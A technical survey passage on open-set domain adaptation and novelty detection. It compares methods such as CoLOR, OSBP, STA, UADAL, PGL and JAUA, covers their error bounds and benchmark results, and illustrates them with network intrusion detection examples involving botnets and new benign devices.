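A domain discriminator tries to label every source record "source" and every target record "target". It therefore learns any difference between the domains, including changes in benign traffic. CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, uses a different rule:

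minimise the share of source records flagged, subject to flagging at least a share α̂ of target records

Here α̂ is a candidate value for the unknown share. The rule does not penalise the model for leaving the other target records unflagged, so it does not encourage flagging known traffic that has merely become more common.

Suppose 90% of source flows fall in cell A and 10% in cell B, while 30% of target flows fall in A, 60% in B and 10% in a third cell, C. All the flows in C come from a botnet. With equal numbers of source and target records, a discriminator makes the fewest mistakes by labelling both B and C "target". It therefore flags 70% of target flows, and only one in seven of those alerts is correct. With α̂ = 0.1, CoLOR's rule flags only C, which raises no false alarms on the source.

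The discriminator would still score C higher than B in this example, so a stricter threshold would fix the problem. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that, under their assumptions, a discriminator can identify the new class given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. They argue for CoLOR when data is limited.

Since nobody knows α in advance, CoLOR tries several values at once:

1. It splits the source and target data into training and validation sets.
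2. It trains a network with one shared representation, a classifier for the K known classes and a separate novelty detector for each candidate α̂. The training loss combines classification errors, false alarms on source records and a penalty for each detector that flags too little of the target.
3. On the validation data, it measures how much of the source and how much of the target each detector flags.
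4. Among the detectors that flag less than 1% of source records, it keeps the one that flags the most target records.

The 1% limit is loose for a network where attacks are rare. If a botnet produces 100 of a million daily flows, a detector that finds exactly those flows loses in step 4 to one that also flags thousands of benign flows. A lower limit would help, and Chaudhari and colleagues leave finding a better way to choose the limit to future work.

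They also prove that a domain discriminator can fail where CoLOR's approach works. Their Theorem 1 concerns linear models with more parameters than training records. The single known class has a centre that moves between source and target, and the new class has its own centre. Under the theorem's conditions, a simplified version of CoLOR has an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while the discriminator's is below 0.5, worse than guessing.

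The discriminator fails because the shift in the known class is a much stronger signal than the new class. A model can use the shift to separate nearly all source and target records, then fit the few new records by memorising their random noise, so it learns nothing that would help identify the new class in later records.

The theorem applies only when new records are very rare. Let N be the number of target records, n the number of new ones, and r the strength of the new class's signal. The theorem requires r to be at least 16/√N, and its limits on the shift imply that r is at most 1/(16√n). Both can hold only if n/N is at most 1/65,536. In a million flows, that allows at most 15 botnet flows, so the example with 100 is outside the theorem's range. The theorem proves that such failures can happen, but the evidence that they happen when new records make up a larger share comes from experiments.

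### How well CoLOR worked

Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR on scene photographs (SUN397), small images (CIFAR100) and Amazon product reviews. They created background shift in the two image datasets by changing the mix of subtypes within each known class, which resembles a change in the mix of activities within benign traffic. For the reviews, they changed the balance of positive and negative opinions and used an unfamiliar product category as the new class.

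The table shows the average AUPRC. The row labelled uPU is a standard positive-unlabelled method that assumes no background shift.

| Method | SUN397, no shift | SUN397, shift | CIFAR100, shift | Amazon, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| uPU | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Open-set method of Saito and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
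| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

SUN397 provides the strongest evidence. New scenes made up about 7% of the target, so a random detector would score about 0.07. Without background shift, the discriminator and uPU scored perfectly, so CoLOR had no advantage. With background shift, the discriminator fell to 0.54 and uPU to 0.21, while CoLOR stayed at 0.91 and beat the methods in the main comparison in 14 of 15 runs. PULSE did poorly even without background shift, so the shift can't be the only reason for its low score.

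The results on the other two datasets give weaker support. On CIFAR100, CoLOR had the highest AUPRC in the main comparison, but it was only 0.33. On the Amazon reviews, CoLOR led uPU by 0.03, but its results had a standard deviation of 0.18. The paper gives conflicting values of α for these two datasets, so it is hard to tell how far the scores are above guessing.

CoLOR's lead disappears on CIFAR100 and the Amazon reviews when methods are compared by OSCR, which also counts accuracy on the known classes. It scored 0.59 on CIFAR100, below PULSE's 0.62, and tied with two other methods at 0.56 on the Amazon reviews. On SUN397 it kept a clear lead, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 for the next best methods.

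Chaudhari and colleagues tested the Amazon data and found that the new product categories were not fully separable from the known ones. They conclude that CoLOR tolerates some violation of the separability assumption. The result is modest because CoLOR outperformed uPU by only a small margin.

The size of the new class also mattered. On SUN397, CoLOR's advantage in AUPRC was clearest when α was below 0.2, and the other methods caught up quickly once α rose above 0.3. Even a random detector's AUPRC falls as α shrinks, which accounts for some of the decline at small α, but that doesn't explain why CoLOR declined less than the others. Benchmarks with a large new class can therefore hide a method's weakness at detecting small ones, which matters in intrusion detection.

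Better representations also helped. With a standard image network, a classifier trained only on source data correctly labelled 72% of the target images from known SUN397 classes, while CoLOR labelled 83% correctly. With CLIP, a network trained on a far larger collection of images and captions, the source-only classifier reached 97% and CoLOR 98%. None of these experiments used network traffic, and it is unclear whether any existing model of flow records would reduce background shift as much as CLIP did for photographs.

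### What the error bounds add

Another line of theory gives an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target. Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation: Theoretical Bound and Algorithm*, derived the first such bound for open-set adaptation. As Li and colleagues restate it, with α for the unknown share,

Rₜ/(1 − α) ≤ Rₛ + 2d + [Uₜ/(1 − α) − Uₛ] + Λ

The terms are:

- Rₜ and Rₛ, the classifier's errors on the target and the source
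- d, the distance between the source records and the target's known records
- Uₜ and Uₛ, the errors the classifier would make if the correct label for every target record, or every source record, were "unknown"
- Λ, which is probably the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains

Li and colleagues describe Λ as a regularisation term, but later work from the group that introduced the bound uses the same symbol for a combined error. The theorem that DANN is based on also ends with a term of this kind.

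The expression in square brackets is called the open-set difference. If each mistake counts as 1, it equals

α(1 − r)/(1 − α) + β − βₜ

where r is recall on the unknown class, and β and βₜ are the false-alarm rates on source and target. With α = 0.2, r = 0.5 and equal false-alarm rates, the open-set difference is 0.125. Anyone who knows α can calculate it without target labels, because it depends only on how much of each domain the detector flags.

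For the same reason, a low open-set difference doesn't prove that the detector found the new class. Suppose α = 0.2 and a detector misses every unknown record, wrongly flags 25% of the target's known records and flags nothing in the source. The difference is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The bound still holds because the distance d must be large in this case. But calculating d requires knowing which target records belong to known classes, which is the original problem.

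*Bridging the Theoretical Bound and Deep Algorithms for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2020) notes that one can train a shallow classifier by minimising the bound. The joint error Λ is harder to reduce, because it depends on how well any single classifier can perform on both domains. *Open-set DA via Joint Error based PU Learning* uses positive-unlabelled learning to estimate an upper limit on this error and minimise it directly.

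For universal adaptation, where the source may also have classes of its own, Li and colleagues derived a bound that compares features and labels together across the shared classes. Evaluating the bound requires target labels, so their method uses its own predictions instead. It alternates between updating the classifier and re-estimating the distance, so early mistakes can affect both.

Without any target data, a method has to assume something about the new class. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for open-set recognition in which imaginary unknown records are spread evenly over the region without source data. If the available classifiers can separate unknown records perfectly, the best classifier for the imaginary records is also the best one for the real ones. The estimation error then shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number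 of training records. But the theory assumes that the known classes stay the same, so more office data would only make the detector label thermostat traffic as new with more confidence.

When the two domains have different features, the problem is harder still. Pham, Wang and colleagues, in *Open-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation* (2025), use one function to convert source records into a shared representation z and another for target records. Their bound is

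Rₜ ≤ (1 − α)Rₛ + [Uₜ − (1 − α)Uₛ] + √2 · (1 − α) · C · (√J₁ + √J₂)

C is the largest possible loss. J₁ uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the distribution of z differs between the source and the target's known records, and J₂ does the same for the joint distribution of z and the label. The open-set difference appears again, multiplied by 1 − α.

Pham and colleagues conclude that some labelled target data are essential because J₂ depends on the target's labels. Without them, the target function could place the building's scans where the source function places benign office traffic, and the building's benign traffic where the source function places office scans. If the two classes were equally common and each had the same distribution as the source class whose place it took, J₁ would be zero even though every label predicted for the building's traffic would be wrong.

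Their method therefore starts with a few labelled target records from the known classes and assigns pseudo-labels to others, which adds a term for pseudo-label errors to the bound. Requiring some labelled target records makes the setting easier than the one Wu and colleagues defined for intrusion data, where the source and target have different features and the target has no labels.

The same paper gives a lower limit on the error. If unknown records have exactly the same representations as source records, and each mistake counts as 1, the limit becomes

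Rₜ ≥ (1 − α)Rₖ + α(1 − β)

where Rₖ is the error on the target's known records. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate then misses 99% of the unknown records, however well it classifies the rest. Pham and colleagues therefore train their method to push the new class away from the known ones while aligning the known classes with each other.

### What the assumptions mean for network traffic

Each assumption corresponds to a fact about the network that the company would have to know from some source other than unlabelled flow records.

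| Assumption | Traffic that breaks it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Each known class looks the same in both domains | The mixture of activities within benign traffic changes | A method such as PULSE may count the change as a new class |
| Each known class has inputs that no other class produces | A new attack imitates the most typical flows of a known class | The method overestimates the known class and underestimates α |
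| The new class lies outside the source's support | A botnet sends messages that look like ordinary web requests | The detector labels the attack benign |
| The target's known records stay within the source's support | A new thermostat sends harmless reports unlike any office traffic | The detector flags the thermostat as a new attack |

Separability is especially fragile in security because attackers can work to break it. An intruder can send a botnet's messages at the same times and in the same sizes as ordinary web requests, whereas a new category of outdoor scene isn't designed to look like an office. Better features might restore the difference, for example by counting how often a camera contacts the same server as well as examining each flow record by itself, but an intruder who knows this can vary the servers.

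Support overlap can fail without any attacker. When a company installs thermostats, cameras and door locks, they add benign traffic that the office never produced, and under CoLOR's assumptions, all of it would count as new. Recording those devices in a clean test network and adding the traffic to the source as benign would widen the source's support. But if a botnet's traffic on a hijacked camera fell within that wider support, separability would fail instead.

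## How can alignment leave the unknown classes out?

The obvious fix for closed-set alignment is to align only the target records that belong to known classes. Without target labels, a method has to guess which records those are, usually from how closely they resemble the source. The problem is circular because the building's scans may not look much like office scans until they are aligned, but alignment does damage as long as it includes the botnet flows.

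The methods below differ in how they make the first guess and how easily later training can correct it. Most date from 2017 to 2022. Researchers developed all of them on images, so the network traffic examples are only illustrative.

### Matching records to classes, with outliers

Panareda Busto and Gall's method from 2017, Assign-and-Transform-Iteratively (ATI), alternates between two steps. It matches target records to source classes, leaving some unmatched, and then moves the source towards the records it matched. Panareda Busto and colleagues write the matching step as an optimisation problem:

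minimise Σₜ (Σ_c d_ct · x_ct + λ · oₜ)

Here d_ct is the squared distance between target record t and the mean of source class c. The variable x_ct is 1 if ATI matches t to c, and oₜ is 1 if ATI leaves t out as an outlier. ATI must either match each record to exactly one class or leave it out, and every class must receive at least one record. Without the last condition, ATI would match a record to the nearest class mean if the squared distance is below λ, and otherwise leave it out.

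The other step finds the matrix W that minimises

½ Σₜ Σ_c x_ct · ‖W S_c − Tₜ‖²

where S_c is the mean of class c and Tₜ is the target record. Outliers have no effect on W. ATI applies W to the source records and matches again, usually settling after three to five rounds. It then trains a linear classifier on the transformed source records and uses it to label the whole target.

ATI's penalty for leaving a record out is λ = ρ(d_max + d_min), where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest squared distances between records and class means, and ρ is normally 0.5. Suppose each flow has two features, with the benign mean at (0, 0) and the scanning mean at (10, 0). The building produces a benign flow at (1, 0), a scan at (12, 0) and a botnet flow at (6, 10). The squared distances range from 1 to 144, so λ = 72.5. ATI leaves the botnet flow out because its squared distances to the scanning mean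 (116) and the benign mean (136) are both greater than λ.

Adding one harmless backup transfer at (0, 30) raises λ to 500.5, because the transfer's squared distance from the scanning mean is 1,000. ATI then matches the botnet flow to scanning. Features such as byte counts often have extreme values like this, so ATI would probably need rescaled features or a different ρ on network traffic.

ATI excludes outliers when it fits W, but not when it assigns the final labels. The final classifier can learn the "unknown" label only if the source has images with that label. Without them, ATI needs a separate rejection rule. Saito and colleagues list ATI's OS on Office as 82.9% with unknown source images and 75.0% with a rejection rule instead.

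Requiring every class to receive a record can also cause errors. If nobody scans the building's network, ATI still has to match some other flow to scanning.

### Letting each record choose a side

Saito and colleagues' method from 2018, known as OSBP, makes the guess during training instead of in a separate step. The classifier has K + 1 outputs, one of them for "unknown". It learns the K known classes from source records in the usual way. For a target record to which it gives probability p of being unknown, the loss is

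L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), with t = 0.5

This loss is smallest at p = 0.5. Training updates the classifier to reduce the loss and the feature extractor to increase it, using a gradient reversal layer, as DANN does.

The effect is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p − t. The table shows one update for each part of the network separately, with a step size of 1.

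| Current p | Slope, p − 0.5 | After the classifier's update | After the extractor's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.656 | 0.740 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.344 | 0.260 |

The classifier's update moves both records towards 0.5, while the extractor's update moves them away from it. The record at 0.7 therefore becomes easier to reject, and the record at 0.3 becomes more like the source. If t were 1, the slope would be negative for every record, and the extractor would push the entire target towards the source, as in closed-set alignment.

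The choice of side is not arbitrary, because the source labels require source records to have a low probability of being unknown, and target records that resemble them tend to get a low probability too. In one experiment on the Office dataset, nearly all target images had low probabilities early in training. After 500 passes through the data, many images from unknown classes had high probabilities and many from known classes had low ones.

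OSBP did much better than the closed-set baselines. On the digit datasets, it averaged 81.7% on the known classes and 85.9% on the unknown ones, compared with 69.4% and 15.3% for DANN. But on the difficult transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, it reached 82.3% on the unknown digits and only 59.1% on the known ones. The network without adaptation reached 63.1% on the known digits, so OSBP's ability to reject unknown digits came with some negative transfer.

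The method's weak point is its fixed value of t. Shermin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Network with Multiple Classifiers for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, point out that if an unknown record's predicted probability of being unknown starts below 0.5, the extractor always pushes the record towards the known classes. Conversely, training pushes a benign thermostat report that starts at 0.7 away from benign traffic, as it would a botnet flow.

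The threshold can also fail when the representation is good. Saito and colleagues tested OSBP on house numbers with no domain shift, and it recognised only 19.2% of the unknown digits. When they replaced its final decision with a separate open-set classifier trained on the same representation, recall rose to 93.1%. Changing t isn't an easy fix, since in a test on Office a higher t made the model label more images "unknown" but lowered both OS and OS*.

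Shermin and colleagues kept OSBP's basic design and added classifiers that estimate how much each target record resembles the known classes and how much it resembles the rest of the target. The resulting weights set how strongly training aligns each record, so the method does not need a hand-set boundary. However, it depends on the added classifiers correctly judging records that look unusual only because the network has changed.

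### Separating first, then aligning

In 2019, Liu, Cao and colleagues, in *Separate to Adapt*, split the work into separation and alignment. Their method, usually called STA, has the following steps:

1. Train one binary classifier per known class on the source, such as "scan or not scan". A target record's similarity to the source is the highest probability that any of them gives it.
2. Take the target records with the highest and lowest similarity, label them known and unknown, and train another binary classifier on them. Applied to the whole target, it gives each record a probability q of being known.
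3. Align source and target with a domain discriminator, as in DANN, but weight each target record by q. Records with a low q instead train the classifier's "unknown" output.

The method can then return to the first step with the improved representation. It also minimises entropy, again weighting by q, so it mainly increases confidence in its predictions for records that are probably known.

The weights raise the limit that complete alignment places on recall. Suppose 20% of target records are unknown, with q = 0.1, and the rest are known, with q = 0.9. The unknown records then carry 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, of the total weight. If training makes the weighted target identical to the source, a detector that flags 1% of source records can recall up to 37% of the unknown ones. Without weights, the limit is 5%. But if the classifier gives every record the same q, the weights have no effect.

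Experiments by Liu and colleagues support the weighting. On Office with ten known classes, STA had an OS of 92.9% and an OS* of 94.1%, which imply that it recognised about 81% of the unknown images. Without weights in the alignment step, it recognised about 60% by the same calculation.

STA has no fixed rejection threshold, and Liu and colleagues found it stable as openness varied from 0 to nearly 1. It can still fail on rare attacks, because openness depends on the number of unknown classes, while the second step selects a share of the records. Suppose the building produces a million flows, 100 of them from the botnet, and STA takes the least similar 1% as examples of unknown traffic. At least 9,900 of those 10,000 examples belong to known classes, and many are probably thermostat reports. Training on them teaches the classifier to treat new devices as attacks.

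### Pushing the unknown records away

STA mostly ignores probable unknowns when it aligns the domains. Jang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this leaves them too close to the known classes, and designed UADAL to move them away. Its domain discriminator has three outputs: source, known target and unknown target. Each target record counts as known with weight q and as unknown with weight 1 − q. The two parts of the network then have these objectives:

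Discriminator: minimise L_source + L_known + L_unknown

Extractor: maximise L_source + L_known − L_unknown

Each L is the discriminator's loss on that group. The extractor makes known target records hard to tell from source records, as in DANN. Because of the minus sign, it also makes unknown target records easier to recognise. If q = 0.1 for a botnet flow, about a tenth of its weight draws it towards the source and the rest pushes it away.

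To estimate q, UADAL trains a classifier on the source and measures the entropy of its predictions on the target. It assumes that new classes produce uncertain predictions, and therefore high entropy. It fits a mixture of two curves to the entropy values, one for known records and one for unknown records, and uses Bayes' rule to compute q. The fit also estimates the unknown share, α, so users don't have to supply it. On two datasets, fitting the curves to a random 10% of the target worked as well as using all of it.

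This estimate depends heavily on α. Suppose a flow's entropy is five times as likely for an unknown record as for a known one. If α = 0.2, then q = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.44, and training pushes the flow away slightly more than it draws it in. If α = 0.001, q is 0.995 and training treats the same flow as known. With so few unknown records, the second curve may also describe difficult known traffic, since nothing ties it to new classes.

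Jang and colleagues prove that if unknown target records do not overlap with known target or source records in the representation, the extractor's objective is optimal exactly when known target and source records have the same distribution. The proof assumes that the known and unknown groups are already identified. A botnet flow that the source classifier labels benign with high confidence has low entropy, so UADAL would pull it towards benign traffic. An unusual thermostat report has high entropy, so UADAL would push it away, whereas STA would mostly leave it out of the alignment.

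Pushing the unknown classes away helped on images. Jang and colleagues kept STA's weights but replaced its alignment with their own, which raised HOS on Office from 72.5% to 85.5%. The full UADAL method reached 88.1%, so most of the gain came from the new alignment and less from the new way of estimating q.

### Growing a set of pseudo-labels

Because early guesses are unreliable, another family of methods starts with only the safest ones. In *Progressive Graph Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2020) rank all target records by the highest probability the model assigns to any known class. Their method, PGL, gives records at the top of the list their predicted class as a pseudo-label and labels those at the bottom "unknown". It then retrains the model, ranks the records again and labels more of them.

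During training, PGL gradually replaces source records with target records pseudo-labelled as the same class. A graph neural network, which computes each record's representation partly from those of similar records, helps align the two domains class by class.

PGL requires the unknown share in advance. With a preset share b and n target records, the number of records it has labelled "unknown" after step m of M is

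b · (m/M) · n

Luo and colleagues set b to 0.6 for Office-Home, 0.85 for VisDA and 0.9 for a version of VisDA with many extra unknown images. Suppose an operator sets b to 0.05 for 100,000 flows from the building, of which 2,000 are botnet flows. If PGL runs to the end, it labels 5,000 flows "unknown", and at least 3,000 of them are from known classes.

Even with a suitable b, PGL can train for too long. In the two experiments that Luo and colleagues plotted, OS and OS* rose at first and then fell as wrong pseudo-labels accumulated. Overall accuracy kept rising because unknown images made up most of the target and PGL labelled more of them correctly. The team stopped training at step 7 on Office-Home and at step 5 on the extended VisDA. Drawing such curves requires target labels.

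PGL's alignment has another weakness. It also uses a domain discriminator, and Jang and colleagues note that this part still includes every target record, whether its class is known or not.

In *Towards Novel Target Discovery Through Open-Set Domain Adaptation*, Jing, Liu and Ding tried to describe the unknown classes as well as reject them. Their method provisionally labels a target record unseen if its highest probability for any known class is below the average for the whole target. It divides the unseen records into clusters, one for each new class, and then clusters the entire target again to correct the first split. Finally, it moves source records towards the target cluster of the same class and away from the other clusters.

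The method also requires descriptive attributes for each source class so that it can learn to predict them for new classes. An analyst might find it useful to know that a cluster of unknown flows contacts a single server at regular intervals, but someone would first have to describe the known attacks in similar terms.

This method replaces PGL's preset share with the assumptions that the number of new classes, K′ − K, is known and that the average probability is a sensible boundary for the first split. In a sample of 1,000 flows, suppose 900 get a probability of 0.95, 98 harmless device flows get 0.80 and two botnet flows get 0.40. The average is about 0.93, so the first split marks 100 flows as unseen, 98 of them harmless. Clustering again might correct this, but two botnet flows are unlikely to form a cluster of their own.

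JAUA, a 2026 method for universal adaptation by Li and colleagues, uses pseudo-labels more cautiously. A classifier trained on the source gives each target record a confidence score, and JAUA labels records below a threshold "unknown". In each of 20 rounds, it selects some of the records with known pseudo-labels and aligns only those with the source. It then updates all the pseudo-labels, so a record can move between the known and unknown groups.

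JAUA's schedule is less gradual for small classes. In each round, it selects up to the same number of records from every class, a limit set by the size of the largest class. Suppose it initially labels 900,000 flows benign and 50,000 as scans. In the first round, it selects up to 900,000/20 = 45,000 flows from each class, which is 5% of the benign flows but 90% of the supposed scans. If the classifier has mistaken botnet flows for scans, most of them could enter the alignment in that round. This problem hardly arises on image datasets with classes of similar size.

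### One stage or two?

OSBP separates and aligns in the same update, while STA first estimates which records are known. Li and colleagues favour gradual separation and object that the error bound of Fang and colleagues ignores the harm from separating all the records at once. They also describe an argument from earlier work that alignment should not start too soon, because known and unknown records have similar weights early in training. Many unknown records would then enter the alignment, and later training may not undo the damage.

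The experimental evidence for repeated separation is mixed:

- STA had an OS of 92.9% when it alternated between separation and alignment, and 92.5% when it did not. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs on several of the domain pairs.
- PGL had an OS of 65.5% on the extended VisDA with gradual labelling, and 54.4% when it labelled everything in one step. However, the one-step version also used a preset unknown share of 0.6 instead of 0.9, so the gap overstates what gradual labelling contributed, or at least can't be credited to it alone.
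- A cleaner test of PGL varied only the size of the steps. Labelling 5% of the target at a time gave an OS of 65.6%, compared with 63.0% for 20% at a time.
- UADAL did better when it updated its estimate of q throughout training than when it estimated q once at the start.

Repetition can also lower accuracy, as it did with PGL. Li and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the first pseudo-labels can spread through later rounds, but argue that their method reduces such errors as it runs.

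*SoDa2* keeps one branch of the model unaligned, which avoids part of the dilemma because information about new classes can survive there even if the aligned branch merges them with known ones. The unaligned branch would also preserve harmless differences between the computer networks, so the method still needs a way to distinguish attacks, such as a botnet, from harmless differences, such as a new thermostat.

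Re-estimating which records belong to unknown classes seems worthwhile when the representation has improved since the first estimate. The number of stages probably matters less than whether a record can leave the group it was first assigned to. OSBP and UADAL keep re-estimating, but both also push each record further toward its current group, which makes a confident early mistake hard to reverse.

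### Results on image benchmarks

How these methods compare depends heavily on the pretrained image network each one starts from. The table shows HOS with three such networks, from experiments that Jang and colleagues ran or collected.

| Method | Office-Home: EfficientNet-B0 | Office-Home: DenseNet-121 | Office-Home: ResNet-50 | VisDA: EfficientNet-B0 | VisDA: DenseNet-121 | VisDA: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
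| DANN | 27.0% | 56.2% | 60.7% | – | – | – |
| OSBP | 58.3% | 62.8% | 64.7% | 57.6% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| STA | 52.8% | 57.1% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
| PGL | – | – | 35.2% | 35.8% | – | 45.3% |
| UADAL | 64.1% | 66.0% | 68.7% | 58.3% | 66.5% | 69.4% |

UADAL leads in every column, though in one it beats OSBP by only 0.7 points. The order of the other methods depends more on the network. On VisDA, OSBP beats STA with EfficientNet-B0 but loses to it with the other two networks. On Office-Home, STA is far ahead of DANN with EfficientNet-B0 but only 0.4 points ahead with ResNet-50, so a better network removed nearly all the benefit of STA's separation step.

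Luo and colleagues reported the best OS on Office-Home for PGL, 74.0%, but their OS and OS* figures imply that it recognised only about a fifth of the unknown images. This is consistent with its low HOS.

Published results for STA are also hard to reconcile. The OS and OS* that Liu and colleagues report on Office correspond to an HOS of about 87%, but Jang and colleagues list 72.5%. Luo and colleagues reran STA on Office-Home with the released code and got an OS of 60.0%, compared with a published 69.5%. Differences in settings or training time could explain these gaps.

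JAUA's 2026 comparison covers the harder universal setting, in which the source also has classes that the target lacks. All figures are HOS. OVANet trains one classifier for each known class to separate that class from everything else, and UAN is the universal method of You and colleagues.

| Method | VisDA | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 30.5% | 63.5% | 56.6% |
| OSBP | 37.7% | – | 44.5% |
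| OVANet | 53.1% | 85.9% | 71.2% |
| Best other method listed | 61.6% | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| JAUA | 62.0% | 91.1% | 75.4% |

HOS on VisDA has roughly doubled since UAN in 2019, but recent methods differ little. JAUA leads the next best by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and Li and colleagues chose most of its settings, including the rejection threshold, by a search on each dataset. The best threshold ranged from −0.5 on Office-Home to 0.5 on another dataset, and finding it may have required target labels.

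Even JAUA recognised only 52.6% of the unknown images on VisDA. Its tables don't include STA, PGL or UADAL. UADAL's higher HOS on VisDA comes from the easier open-set setting, so it doesn't show that UADAL is the better method. OSBP, for example, scored 60.7% in the open-set setting with ResNet-50 but only 37.7% in the universal comparison.

It is unclear whether large pretrained models change the ranking. *Mixture-of-Experts for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (2023) reran most competing methods, including OSBP, STA, PGL and UADAL, on the same pretrained transformer to make the comparison fair. But that transformer is about the size of ResNet-50, so the results provide little evidence of how the methods would rank on much larger models.

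Adaptation improved known-class accuracy only slightly in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment with CLIP. This is the strongest hint that alignment helps less when a model already represents both domains similarly, though such a model may still mix new classes with known ones.

### Extra source classes and missing source data

In universal adaptation, the source can also contain classes that the target lacks, a problem that open-set methods do not address. If the office data contain denial-of-service attacks and the building has none, a method that aligns the whole source can pull some of the building's flows towards that class. JAUA therefore has two extra outputs, one for source-only classes and one for target-only classes, and aligns only the classes it predicts both domains share. An operator with a long list of old attacks probably faces this setting more often than the pure open-set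 one.

In source-free adaptation, the method receives a trained model and unlabelled target data, but no source records. A company might choose this because office traffic contains private information. OSBP, STA and UADAL all use source records during alignment, so they can't run unchanged. ATI's matching step needs only the mean of each class, which a company could share more easily, but its final classifier trains on transformed source records. Pseudo-labelling is easier to adapt to this setting, but if the model starts labelling botnet flows as "scanning", there are no source labels to correct it.

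Test-time adaptation updates the model as traffic arrives, so the model may process each record only once. This suits a live detector but conflicts with methods that rank or cluster the whole target dataset. If one flow in 10,000 comes from the botnet, a batch of 256 flows has about a 2.5% chance of containing any botnet traffic. If the least familiar flows in each batch are always treated as unknown, the model will train almost entirely on false examples of unknown classes. Keeping a longer history of traffic would help but would slow the response. Either way, an intruder who can send traffic to the network can influence what the detector learns from it.

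## How does a detector decide that a record is unknown?

To label a record unknown, a detector needs a novelty score, which measures how unfamiliar the record is, and a threshold on that score. Domain adaptation changes the representation used to compute the score, but the decision step stays much the same. The detectors below derive both the score and the threshold from source data alone, which makes that step easier to examine.

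### Novelty scores

A neural network uses the representation z of a flow record x to compute one raw score vⱼ for each known class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(vⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ). Researchers have built novelty scores from each of these quantities.

| Score | Formula | The record looks new when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | maxⱼ pⱼ | Low |
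| Gap between the two highest probabilities | p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ | Small |
| Entropy | −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ | High |
| Energy | −ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) | High |
| Distance to the nearest class centre | minⱼ √((z − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)) | Large |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | Large |
| Highest one-versus-rest output | maxⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(−vⱼ)) | Low |

Converting raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1 discards the scores' overall level. Suppose a flow gets raw scores of 6 for benign, 3 for scanning and 1 for denial of service, which give it a 94.6% probability of being benign. A second flow with raw scores of 1, −2 and −4 has the same probabilities and entropy, although its scores are much lower. Its energy is different, at −1.05 compared with −6.05 for the first flow.

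Bendale and Boult (2015) write in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a probability threshold rejects uncertain predictions, which is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. Only a small fraction of the unknown images they studied produced uncertain predictions. In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025) used the gap between the top two class scores, and entropy, to flag doubtful predictions on network traffic. A second classifier, trained to predict when the first was wrong, did better than either measure.

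The distance score compares a record's representation z with the average representation μⱼ of each known class. The version that uses the matrix C, which describes how the representations vary, is called the Mahalanobis distance. It gives more weight to differences in directions where known records hardly vary. The choice of score can matter more than the choice of network. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which identifies plant diseases by smell, reports that the same network had an AUROC on withheld diseases of 0.567 when the score was the highest class probability and 0.971 when it was the Mahalanobis distance.

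Reconstruction error is the difference between a record x and x̂, the version that an autoencoder network rebuilds after compressing x. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic should rebuild unfamiliar records badly, though some attacks are simple enough to rebuild well. One-versus-rest outputs come from K separate yes-or-no classifiers, such as "scan or not scan". These outputs do not have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low for a flow from an unseen class such as botnet.

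### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number. Cruz and colleagues tried probability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3 but did not settle on one. An operator can't tell from a fixed number how many false alarms to expect.

A detector decides that a record is unknown by comparing its score with a quantile of the source scores. The energy-based flow classifier of Souza and colleagues sets each class's threshold at the 95th percentile of that class's training scores, so about 5% of benign training flows exceed the benign threshold. At that rate, a million benign flows a day would produce up to 50,000 false alerts.

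*From Flows to Functions* (2025), which identifies types of smart device from their traffic, rejects records whose similarity to the known classes is more than three standard deviations below average. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, this rejects 0.13% of known records. For other distributions, it can reject up to 10%.

A threshold set at a quantile can flag more normal records than intended, even when the test data come from the same source. *MI²DAS* (Lian and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) modelled the normal traffic in Edge-IIoTset as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of likelihood. Its three best models wrongly flagged 9.5% to 10.0% of normal test records, about twice the intended 5%.

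Background shift makes the gap much larger. Suppose the novelty scores of benign office flows follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of these flows exceed. Traffic from the building's thermostats and cameras then raises the average benign score but leaves the standard deviation at 1.

| Average benign score in the building | Benign flows flagged | False alerts per million flows |
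|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 92,000 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 372,000 |

If botnet scores average 3 with the same spread, the detector catches 75 of 100 botnet flows in every row.

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the actual rate exceeds the expected rate by a larger factor. At a threshold of 3.72, 0.01% of office flows raise an alarm. In the building, where the average benign score is 1, the rate is 0.33%, which is 33 times as high, compared with nine times for the looser threshold.

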